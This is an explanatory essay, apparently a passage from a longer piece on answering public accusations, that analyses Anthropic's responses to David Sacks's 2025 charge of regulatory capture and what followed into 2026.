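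A company that defends itself has an obvious interest. In October 2025 Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark published a talk that described AI as a "real and mysterious creature" (Nextgov, *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies*, 2025). On 14 October David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (Pietsch, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, 2025). Sacks's theory was that Anthropic used fear to win strict rules that only it could easily meet, shutting out competitors.

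Sacks's charge combined several claims. Anthropic did want regulation. According to Axios' *New AI battle* (2025), it had called a proposed moratorium on state AI laws "too blunt" and later endorsed a major bill in California. It is unlikely that one company was mainly responsible for the activity in the states, because legislators in all 50 introduced AI bills that year. It is disputed whether the rules would damage start-ups, but the Californian law, SB 53, put its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Nobody outside Anthropic can check what its executives privately wanted. Axios thought both sides might be hypocrites, since Sacks himself came from technology investment and Anthropic was spending billions to advance a technology it said it feared.

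Under the procedure, Anthropic had good reason to answer the parts of the charge that could be checked. Sacks was a decision-maker, and his position guaranteed the charge a large audience. No vote was imminent, so the company could take its time. It was well placed to describe its record but not to vouch for its own motives.

Clark responded first, calling the attack "perplexing" and Anthropic "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A week after Sacks's post, Anthropic's chief executive published *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025). In it, he strongly agreed with Vice President JD Vance's recent comments on AI. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pushes Back After Criticism From White House Official* (2025) reported that Amodei objected to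 "inaccurate claims" about the company's policies, pointed to its praise for several of Trump's executive orders, and mentioned meeting the president in July. He also repeated that Anthropic favoured a national standard for AI.

The statement was closer to publishing the facts than to a full rebuttal, because Amodei did not say outright what had prompted it. The accusation was already in the news, so there was less reason to leave it out than if few people had heard it. 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* supplied the missing background and put Anthropic's denial of political bias in its headline, so readers saw the company's name alongside the word "woke". A shorter answer might have worked better. It could have quoted Sacks's claim about start-ups once, given the revenue threshold in SB 53, and ignored his theory about motives. The founder of a start-up below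 the threshold would have been more persuasive than Amodei.

Anthropic found an outside defender in LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*. But Hoffman is a prominent Democratic donor, and the people Anthropic most needed to persuade worked for Trump. His support may have reassured people who already liked the company.

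Anthropic also tried quieter methods. In December, Amodei held meetings in Washington that Semafor's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on relationship repair tour in DC* described as an attempt to repair relations. Private talks suited the problem because a few officials mattered far more to the company than the public did.

Sacks did not change his mind. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) reports that in August 2026 he again accused Amodei of pursuing regulatory capture, and that Anthropic issued another denial, this time about words that others had attributed to Amodei. The first reply may still have influenced legislators or officials who never said so. But Amodei could not disprove a theory about his own motives, and Sacks could repeat it whenever Anthropic supported another rule.
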